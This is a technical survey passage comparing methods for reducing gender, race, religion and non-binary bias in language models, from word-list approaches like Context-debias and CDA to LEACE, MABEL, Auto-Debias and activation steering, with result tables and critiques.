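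They first applied SentenceDebias, INLP, CDA and several other methods, though not Context-debias, to fully trained BabyLMs and to BERT. The changes in bias and performance in the BabyLMs closely matched those in BERT, with a canonical correlation of 0.98. That figure is probably too high, because canonical correlation uses the weighting of bias and performance that maximises the match, and there were only about eight interventions.

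They then pre-trained the small model from scratch on altered text. CDA made the text 59% longer and clearly reduced bias. A control run that duplicated random sentences instead lowered performance as much but reduced bias only a little. This is good evidence that the swapped words caused most of CDA's reduction in bias, and few studies of list-based methods include such a control. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. Having a language model rewrite references to race and gender reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance.

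Trhlik and colleagues caution that models which fill in blanks, as theirs do, cannot replace large text-generating models in such research.

### What a text-generating model would need

Unlike BERT, models such as GPT and Llama compute a word's vector only from that word and the ones before it. In "The nurse said she was tired", the vector for "nurse" cannot reflect "she". When "She" opens a sentence, its vector is always the same, so averaging over thousands of such sentences gives the same result as using one.

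The bias also appears somewhere else. After "The nurse laughed because", the model picks the next word using the vector at "because". Call this vector h, and let u(she) and u(he) be the vectors that the model uses to score the two pronouns. Then

log [P(she) / P(he)] = h · (u(she) − u(he))

The pronouns are equally likely when h is orthogonal to the difference between their vectors. Context-debias would instead act on the vector at "nurse", and could affect the vector at "because" only indirectly. Applying its stricter requirement to h would give both pronouns a score of zero, even where a pronoun is the natural next word.

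A version for text-generating models would therefore have to cover the words after the target word. It would also need a much broader regulariser, because people use these models for far more than sentences about women and men. Even then it might miss the harm that matters, because a model that screens job applicants can answer "No", which contains neither an attribute word nor a target word.

### Editing Llama with a list of professions

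Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, come closer to what such a model needs. Their method, 2DAMA, takes 219 stereotyped professions from the list by Bolukbasi and colleagues and puts them into 11 templates, such as "The X laughed because". It records the inputs U to some of the model's middle and upper layers and works out which layer outputs would make each pronoun most likely. It then looks for new weights P that solve

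minimise E‖PU − V‖² subject to Cov(PU, Z) = 0

V is the layer's normal output and Z is the gender signal. The new weights should change the output as little as possible while leaving it uncorrelated with gender, a statistical counterpart of orthogonality. The "dual" part uses a second list, of 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", to find directions that carry factual gender and exempt them.

The test used professions from the same source that were not among the 219. For each, the researchers took the probability of "he" minus that of "she" and fitted

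y = aₛ xₛ + a_f x_f + b

where xₛ and x_f are human ratings of how stereotyped and how factually gendered the word is. A good method lowers aₛ and preserves a_f. The last columns show how much more accurately the model resolves pronouns in stereotyped sentences than in anti-stereotyped ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Stereotype effect aₛ, before | After | Factual effect a_f, before | After | Pronoun gap, before | After |
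|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.187 | 33.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.206 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.209 | 36.8 | 18.7 |

The stereotype effect fell by about half on professions not used for debiasing. This is more direct evidence of generalisation to off-list words than anyone has published for Context-debias with gender, although the professions used for debiasing and those held out came from the same list.

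The protection of factual gender is less convincing, since the factual effect fell by 36% to 40%. Without the dual step, the Llama 3 model had a stereotype effect of 0.084 and a factual effect of 0.157, which is 1.9 times as large. With the step, the factual effect was 1.5 times as large as the stereotype effect. On that model, the step seems mostly to have weakened the debiasing. On Llama 2 13B, it separated the two effects slightly better.

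The damage to other abilities was modest. Accuracy on school science questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, a far smaller loss than Context-debias caused in RoBERTa.

### Removing a direction while the model runs

Other researchers don't change the model's weights, but remove a direction from its vectors as it runs. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, computed directions from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. They tested ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on four kinds of bias, giving 40 runs per method.

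Removing the direction from one late layer lowered the StereoSet stereotype score in 35% of runs, and removing it from the last five layers did so in 42.5%. An edit with no systematic effect would lower the score about half the time, so these results are not evidence that the method works. One possible reason is that the researchers computed the direction in the final layer but also removed it from earlier layers, where gender may lie in a different direction.

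Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had much better results with larger models from the Gemma and Mistral families. They collected the models' vectors on invented decision prompts in which names or pronouns signalled race and gender. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' averages, rescaled it and called the resulting direction u. They then changed every vector v to

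v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts about men average 5 along this direction and texts about women average 3. Projection would set every text to 0, a value that the model may never meet in normal use, whereas this method sets it to 4. In early trials, setting the value to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

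The test was a hiring task with real résumés. All the models looked nearly fair until the prompt included details about a company. Mistral's gap in interview rates then rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. The edit kept all gaps below 2.5 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than half a point in two models and by 3.7 points in the worst case.

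This is a strong result for transfer, since the directions came from short artificial prompts. But the researchers point out that they neutralised decisions without trying to erase associations, so the edited models may still link "nurse" with women.

### How far such methods are used today

No published work seems to apply the Context-debias objective to a large text-generating model. Newer papers tend to prefer other list-based methods, even for BERT. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) uses CDA on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* still takes its sentences from News-commentary and its gender words from an existing list, but it compares its BERT results with those of INLP, SentenceDebias and other methods, not Context-debias.

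*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tests its method on Llama and Mistral against prompting, edits to individual neurons and one training-based method, but not against Context-debias. Researchers still use gender directions, but increasingly compute them from whole sentences. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), for example, computes one from sentences written by ChatGPT and uses it to check how far a model's decisions depend on gender. Publications don't show what AI companies do internally.

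### Race and religion

Kaneko and Bollegala left other kinds of bias to future work. One obstacle is the word lists. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, used 57 pairs of words for gender but only six sets of three for race and six for religion. The race sets contain just ten different words, among them "black", "white", "africa", "america" and "china". Swapping these words can change "a white wall" to "a black wall", and the list uses "america" as a word for white people. The religious words are less ambiguous, but "church" and "mosque" differ in more than the religion they belong to.

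The next table gives their results for BERT. SEAT is the average effect size (ideally 0), and CrowS is the CrowS-Pairs score (ideally 50).

| Method | Gender SEAT | Race SEAT | Religion SEAT | Gender CrowS | Race CrowS | Religion CrowS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.492 | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 0.612 | 0.439 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 0.639 | 0.460 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
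| CDA | 0.722 | 0.569 | 0.339 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 0.554 | 0.377 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 55.2 |

SentenceDebias and INLP, which project out a direction, worked for gender but did almost nothing for race. Meade and colleagues conclude that debiasing is less consistent for biases other than gender. On BERT, however, CDA worked better for race and religion than for gender. Dropout, which uses no word list, did about as well, so much of CDA's benefit may come from the extra training on Wikipedia. Trhlik and colleagues recently found that INLP aimed at race also failed to reduce bias in BERT or the BabyLMs, and made all of them less accurate.

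In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) trained a small network to find the weight changes that separate two groups, reusing the race and religion words of Meade and colleagues. In BERT, RoBERTa and other small models, the network's output correlated with the correct group at 0.96 or higher for race and religion. In the newer Llama 3.2, the correlation was 0.99 for "he" and "she" but only 0.79 to 0.90 for race and religion. Drechsel and Herbold think this is because Llama splits many of the race and religion words into pieces. They also found that a feature trained to separate "Black" from "White" often separated white from non-white instead, grouping Asian words with Black ones.

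Racial words such as "white" would also cause problems for Context-debias, because it averages each attribute word's embeddings over news commentary. "White" must often be part of "White House" there, so training would push target words away from American politics as well as from race. Ungless and colleagues avoided this by using warmth and competence terms as attribute words instead. Their study is still the main evidence that the Context-debias objective can reduce racial bias, and their approach doesn't require knowing the specific stereotype about each group in advance.

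Newer work also often uses names to signal race, with mixed results. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, reduced racial bias in a Gemma model's decisions by 37% to 57%. But a small change to the prompt template could change how the model represented race, so they recommend debiasing case by case. In larger models, by contrast, Karvonen and Marks used directions based partly on names, and these also removed most of the bias when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. The two studies differ in model size and in how they find and edit the representation, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

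A person's way of writing can suggest their race without any racial terms or names, so a list of such words would miss it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines models that continue text in this dialect with standard English. Adjusting the activations of six models lowered one measure of the bias by 7% to 21%. Even then, the models continued in the dialect only 50% to 66% of the time.

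Removing one bias can also make another worse. Across the four methods that Chand and colleagues tested, StereoSet's combined score for an untargeted bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases. The religion test has only 78 items, so its results are noisy. Still, anyone who debiases for gender should check race and religion as well.

### Non-binary gender

Context-debias could use non-binary attribute words without changing its loss, but models may represent these words poorly. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of continuations such as "a man", "nonbinary" and "genderfluid". They compared these with 47 random nouns that don't refer to people. Some models consistently gave the random nouns a higher probability than the words for transgender and gender-diverse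 people. The average vector for such a word may carry little usable meaning, in which case making "nurse" orthogonal to it would achieve little.

A list of professions also misses much of the harm. Hafner and colleagues completed sentences such as "The person who is transgender has" with 110 illnesses and found that most models linked the identities in these sentences with mental illness. Context-debias would need words for illnesses in its target list to address this.

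Adding "transgender" to the attribute list would also make the regulariser preserve whatever the model has already learned about transgender people, including the link to illness. Adding "they" would cause a different problem, because the word is very common and usually plural. Context-debias discards sentences with two attribute words, so it would drop every sentence that contains both "she" and "they".

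Few researchers have had to deal with these problems. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which treated gender as binary.

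## Can debiasing do without hand-made lists?

The word lists in Context-debias have gaps, odd entries and at least one word in two conflicting roles. Researchers have therefore tried to get the same information from dictionaries, the model itself, labelled texts and pairs of sentences. Most of these methods still use some gendered words.

### Dictionary definitions

Kaneko and Bollegala, who introduced Context-debias in 2021, also proposed a method that year that uses dictionary definitions. In *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, they assume that a word's vector reflects both its meaning and the biases in the training text, while its definition gives only the meaning. Anything in the vector that goes beyond the definition may therefore be bias.

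Their method works on static embeddings. It turns a word's definition in WordNet into a vector s, which is a weighted average of the vectors of the words in the definition. It then takes the word's own vector w and subtracts the part that points along s:

φ = w − (projection of w onto s)

A small network, the encoder E, produces the debiased vector E(w). It is trained to keep enough information in E(w) to reconstruct both the original vector and the definition, and to make E(w) orthogonal to E(φ). The orthogonality term is a squared inner product, as in Context-debias, but with φ in place of the attribute words. The encoder accepts any vector, so it also changes the vectors of words that aren't in the dictionary.

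A person still has to choose the dictionary, set the weights of the three aims and decide whether to use every sense of a word or only the most common one. The method does not require users to specify which bias to remove, but it also gives them no way to target gender. The table gives WEAT effect sizes before and after debiasing. The last test measures whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, which is a harmless association.

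| Test | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| Science and arts | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.46 → 1.35 | 1.48 → 1.54 | 1.29 → 1.09 |

Both gender scores got worse in GloVe. In fastText, the flower score fell by 0.20 and the two gender scores by 0.28, so a general weakening of associations may account for much of the improvement.

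Kaneko and Bollegala also compared their dictionary method with list-based ones on the GloVe embedding used for GN-GloVe. The dictionary method reduced the science score from 1.22 to 1.05, while hard debiasing brought it to −0.11. For mathematics, the dictionary method reduced the score from 0.49 to 0.35, while GN-GloVe brought it to 0.00. On each test, the dictionary method beat some list-based methods, but a list-based method came closest to zero.

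Dictionaries contain stereotypes too. WordNet defines one sense of "nurse" as "a woman who is the custodian of children", and its definition of "homemaker" mentions a wife and her husband's income. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that such definitions are why several occupations stayed close to the feminine end of the gender direction after debiasing. A bigger problem may be that their method represents a definition by averaging the vectors of its words. Even a neutral definition of "nurse" will contain words like "caring", and if the vector for "caring" leans towards "she", the average will too. The method then preserves that lean as part of the word's meaning.

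### Searching for biased prompts

Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) designed Auto-Debias to look for stereotypes in a model's own predictions rather than depend on a text collection such as News-commentary, which may not contain the stereotypes the model has learned.

The method first searches for short strings of words that make the model treat "he" and "she" differently. It puts a gendered word at the start, a candidate string in the middle and a blank at the end, and compares the model's predictions for the blank. If p is the distribution of predictions after "he" and q the distribution after "she", the disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

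JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is zero when the predictions are identical. The search starts with single words from the 5,000 most frequent in Wikipedia, keeps the 100 with the highest JSD, extends each by one word, and repeats until the prompts are five words long. This yields 500 prompts, most of them ungrammatical, such as "professional domestic real" and "former united free". The second stage fine-tunes the model to minimise the JSD on these prompts.

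The search is automatic, but it takes two word lists as input. One contains pairs such as "he" and "she". The other contains stereotyped words such as "manager" and "receptionist", and the search considers only these words' probabilities in the blank. For gender, Guo and colleagues took both lists from Context-debias. Auto-Debias therefore replaces the text but still needs the lists, and a stereotyped occupation missing from the second list has no direct influence on which prompts the search finds. Guo and colleagues say that choosing the words carefully is crucial and difficult. They suggest asking a model to complete "the man/woman has a job as" to find more stereotyped words, but leave this to future work. The later *General Phrase Debiaser* extends the search to phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art", but also needs words like "man" and "woman".

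Guo and colleagues report an average SEAT score of 0.14 for BERT after Auto-Debias and 0.53 after Context-debias, but these averages aren't comparable. The first covers six tests and the second covers three. The Context-debias figures also match those of its sentence-level variant, not the recommended one. BERT's SEAT-6 score before debiasing differs too, at 0.48 in Guo and colleagues' paper and 1.04 in the Context-debias paper.

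There is better evidence that Auto-Debias does less damage than Context-debias. RoBERTa classified 94% of film reviews correctly both before and after Auto-Debias, whereas Context-debias made it much less accurate. Auto-Debias did make RoBERTa worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical, lowering its score from 0.52 to 0.46. Guo and colleagues warn that more prompts, more words and longer training make a model fairer on SEAT but worse at modelling language.

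### Labelled examples

INLP and LEACE remove gender information using labelled examples, such as biographies marked as describing a woman or a man. Neither needs a target list.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP, which finds each direction by training a linear classifier to predict the label. INLP projects out that direction and repeats the process until no linear classifier predicts the label better than guessing.

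INLP needs labelled data, and the labels can themselves depend on word lists. In their experiment with GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 most feminine and 7,500 most masculine words by their positions on the line from "she" to "he", so thousands of labels depended on a list of two words. Meade and colleagues adapted INLP to language models by using a word list to label Wikipedia sentences according to whether they contained a masculine word, a feminine word or neither.

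Meade and colleagues report that INLP, using those labels, lowered the StereoSet gender score from 60.3 to 57.3 for BERT and from 62.7 to 60.2 for GPT-2. SentenceDebias, which uses attribute words in pairs, lowered the scores to 59.4 and 56.1. Compared with using a word list as pairs, turning it into labels worked better for BERT and worse for GPT-2.

After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a linear classifier could no longer tell masculine-leaning words from feminine-leaning ones (49.3% accuracy), but a small neural network still could (85.0%). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well and changed other relationships between words less, although INLP had better WEAT scores.

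### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier computes a score a · x + b, and its average over a group depends only on the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average for both. The paper proves that no linear predictor of gender can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same answer, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The converse also holds, so equal averages are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of protection.

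Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, LEACE removes one direction.

The guarantee covers the data used to compute the formula, not new text. It also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. For example, if every man has a score of 0 and women are split evenly between −1 and 1, the averages are equal, but a classifier that uses distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. Finally, the guarantee applies to the groups as a whole, so women and men in the same profession can still differ.

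In fact, they usually must. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while the proportions for men are reversed. If female and male nurses had the same average vector n, and female and male surgeons the same average s, the overall averages would be

women: 0.8n + 0.2s  men: 0.2n + 0.8s

These are equal only if n = s, in which case the averages no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons. A method that equalises the overall averages and keeps the professions apart must therefore leave or create a difference between women and men within at least one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two-way labels and confirms it on image embeddings. After LEACE, information about whether a patient had a chest tube was still detectable among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The paper's variant of LEACE instead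 equalises the averages within each class, which requires labels for both the task and the sensitive attribute.

This may explain the result for biographies in *LEACE*. The researchers applied the method to the last layer of BERT and trained a classifier to predict professions. The gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. The gap compares women and men within each profession, and LEACE's guarantee does not apply within professions. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so each round of INLP in their classification experiments used examples from only one randomly chosen profession.

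When removing stereotypes, the choice of labels matters as much as the mathematics. If the labels record whether a sentence contains "she" or "he", the guarantee concerns the difference between those sentences. A sentence that mentions a nurse but contains no gendered word has no gender label, so the proof doesn't show that "nurse" will become neutral.

### Sentence pairs instead of target words

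In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) dropped the target list but kept the attribute list. They started from two collections of sentence pairs in which people had marked whether the second sentence follows from the first. For instance, "A woman is repairing a vehicle" follows from "A woman is fixing a car engine". They selected the pairs that contain a gendered word and made a copy of each with the gender swapped, here replacing "woman" with "man".

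Training then combines three losses. The first pulls the two sentences of a pair together and pushes apart sentences that don't belong together. It treats the swapped second sentence as not belonging to the original first one, so the model has a reason to keep "woman" and "man" distinct. The second loss addresses bias. If p and h are the vectors for an original pair, and p′ and h′ those for its swapped copy, it is the average of

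(cos(p′, h′) − cos(p, h))²

The model should give the two sentences the same similarity score whether they are about women or men. The third loss trains the model to fill in missing words so that it keeps its general ability.

The second loss acts on whole sentences, and so on every word in them, which means no one has to list "engineer" or "nurse". The vocabulary of the sentence pairs in effect replaces the target list, but it has its own gaps. One of the two collections consists of short sentences based on image captions, which probably seldom include words such as "accountant". The swapping still uses a list of gendered pairs from earlier work, and He, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this list is incomplete.

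They ran Context-debias themselves on the same smaller BERT, so this is one of the few direct comparisons. The pronoun gaps are between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

| Test | No debiasing | Context-debias | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 60.3 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 57.3 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Inference test, Net Neutral (ideal 100) | 79.9 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
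| Pronoun gap, sentences needing world knowledge | 32.8 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| Pronoun gap, sentences that grammar resolves | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Biographies, gap in true positive rates | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| GLUE average (higher is better) | 81.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 |

MABEL did better than Context-debias on every test here. It may have led on the inference test partly because the researchers trained all the models for that test on a collection that MABEL had already used. On biographies, neither method made much difference.

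The table also shows that Context-debias narrowed both pronoun gaps by 20% or more. These sentences name stereotyped occupations, so the result fits the idea that the method helps most when a task contains the kind of word it trained on.

The collapse that Yang and colleagues saw with Context-debias may have happened because BERT's original layer for predicting words no longer suited the altered model. Another experiment supports this explanation. When He, Xia and colleagues left out MABEL's third loss, the language modelling score fell from 84.6 to 55.8, and they attributed the drop to the same mismatch.

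### Lists written by a language model

A language model can also write the lists. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, asked GPT-4.1 for feminine and masculine words 15 times, with 300 words per run. After removing duplicates, they had 1,154 feminine and 1,358 masculine words. They kept the pairs that were most frequent in their text collection, which left 324. One of the researchers then checked these by hand and approved only 142.

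For comparison, the researchers applied the same criteria to a published list of 222 pairs, and 171 passed. They rejected 23% of the published pairs and 56% of the machine-written ones. GPT-4.1's raw output contained about 80% of the feminine words and 84% of the masculine words on the checked reference list. The final 142 pairs covered about 56% of the reference words, partly because the researchers had discarded rare words. These pairs also included 46 feminine and 47 masculine words that the reference list lacked.

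The rejected words show why someone needs to check GPT-4.1's suggestions. It proposed "manageress" and "manager" as a gendered pair, although "manager" can refer to anyone. For religion, it gave "European" as a word for Christians and "conservative" as a word for Jews. For age, it associated "respected" with old people. Some of these suggestions are stereotypes, so an unchecked list could introduce bias into a debiasing method. People also had to choose the groups, write six criteria for a suitable word and provide examples.

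Görge and colleagues used the 142 pairs to debias a text collection. They first removed strongly stereotyped sentences. Because the text had about 2.5 times as many masculine words as feminine ones, they then replaced masculine words with feminine ones. Simple swaps gave an acceptable result in 40% of a sample of sentences. This rose to 77% when a language model chose most of the words and checked the results.

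They then fine-tuned three models on the debiased text and, as a control, on the original text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle columns give the share of gendered words that were feminine when the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". These shares are calculated from the imbalance scores in the paper.

| Fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Feminine share, female-stereotyped jobs | Feminine share, male-stereotyped jobs | Difference in points |
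|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 71% | 21% | 50 |
| Original | 60.3 | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Debiased, simple swaps | 63.1 | 85% | 64% | 21 |
| Debiased, checked swaps | 62.5 | 74% | 47% | 27 |

On CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuning on the original text reduced bias more than fine-tuning on either debiased version. Results on the other standard benchmarks were mixed, and Görge and colleagues conclude that debiased text doesn't consistently produce less biased models. They also criticise earlier studies that compared a debiased model only with the model before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on ordinary text can produce much of the same improvement.

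The job completions are more encouraging than that conclusion implies. The difference between the two kinds of job shrank in all three models, and by more than with the original text. But the models also used more feminine words for every job, as expected when all the swaps go from masculine to feminine. This moved the completions for jobs such as nursing further from an even split. In the smallest model, simple swaps raised the feminine shares to 98% and 84%, and part of the narrowing there may have occurred only because the higher share could not rise much further.

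### Are contrasting prompts just another list?

Gender directions computed from prompts, such as the one that Chand and colleagues used, have the general form

d = average over templates of [h(template with "she") − h(template with "he")]

where h is the model's vector for the whole prompt. If only the gendered word changes, this is the pair difference of Bolukbasi and colleagues with a sentence around it, so someone has still chosen the attribute words. Karvonen and Marks signalled gender and race through names and pronouns, which also have to come from somewhere. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* had ChatGPT write the sentences, which leaves the choice of words to another model. Methods that edit weights have the same dependence. 2DAMA puts listed professions into templates, and BIASEDIT uses the words that crowd workers wrote for StereoSet.

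Unlike word lists, prompts can reproduce the setting in which a model makes a decision, such as a hiring task, and they need no target words. But the setting is another possible source of error, since Nguyen and Tan found that a small change to a template could alter how a model represented race. A useful check would be to compute the gender direction separately from pronouns, from names and from plain statements such as "The applicant is a woman". The choice of words matters little if the three directions nearly coincide, but if they diverge, removing one will leave much of the others in place, as with gender directions from different languages.

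Self-Debias, introduced by Schick and colleagues in 2021, comes closer to working without a list. A person writes a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as "the following text discriminates against people because of their gender". The model predicts the next word with and without this description, and the method lowers the probability of words that the description made more likely. In tests by Meade and colleagues, Self-Debias reduced BERT's StereoSet score for race from 57.0 to 54.3, more than any of the four other methods. For gender, the score fell only from 60.3 to 59.3. The method relies on what the model has already learned about discrimination. It changes neither weights nor vectors, so it can't help a classifier built on the model.

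### The case for keeping lists

The next table shows what each method still takes from a person.

| Method | Gendered words | Stereotyped words | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary-based debiasing | No | No | A dictionary |
| Auto-Debias | Yes | Yes | A vocabulary for prompts |
| INLP and LEACE | Often, to create labels | No | Labelled examples |
| MABEL | Yes, as pairs to swap | No | Labelled sentence pairs |
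| Directions from prompts | Usually | No | Templates |
| Self-Debias | No | No | A description of the bias |

Lists are easier to make than these inputs, and a person can read one in full. Anyone who looks at the Context-debias lists can see that "maid" is on both, delete it from one and run the method again. A sexist definition is much harder to spot among the more than 50,000 words that the dictionary method trains on, and skew in a set of labels may not be visible.

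An explicit list also makes it possible to test generalisation. Zhao and colleagues could score unseen pairs separately because they knew exactly which pairs GN-GloVe had used. With MABEL, any word in about 134,000 sentences may have influenced training, so words that are new to the method are harder to find.

But being able to inspect a list helps only if someone does. Nobody removed "monastery" and "governor" when the lists passed from one project to the next. It is also easier to spot bad entries in a list than missing ones. Language models can help find missing entries by proposing hundreds of candidates in minutes, provided that a person checks them and publishes the result.
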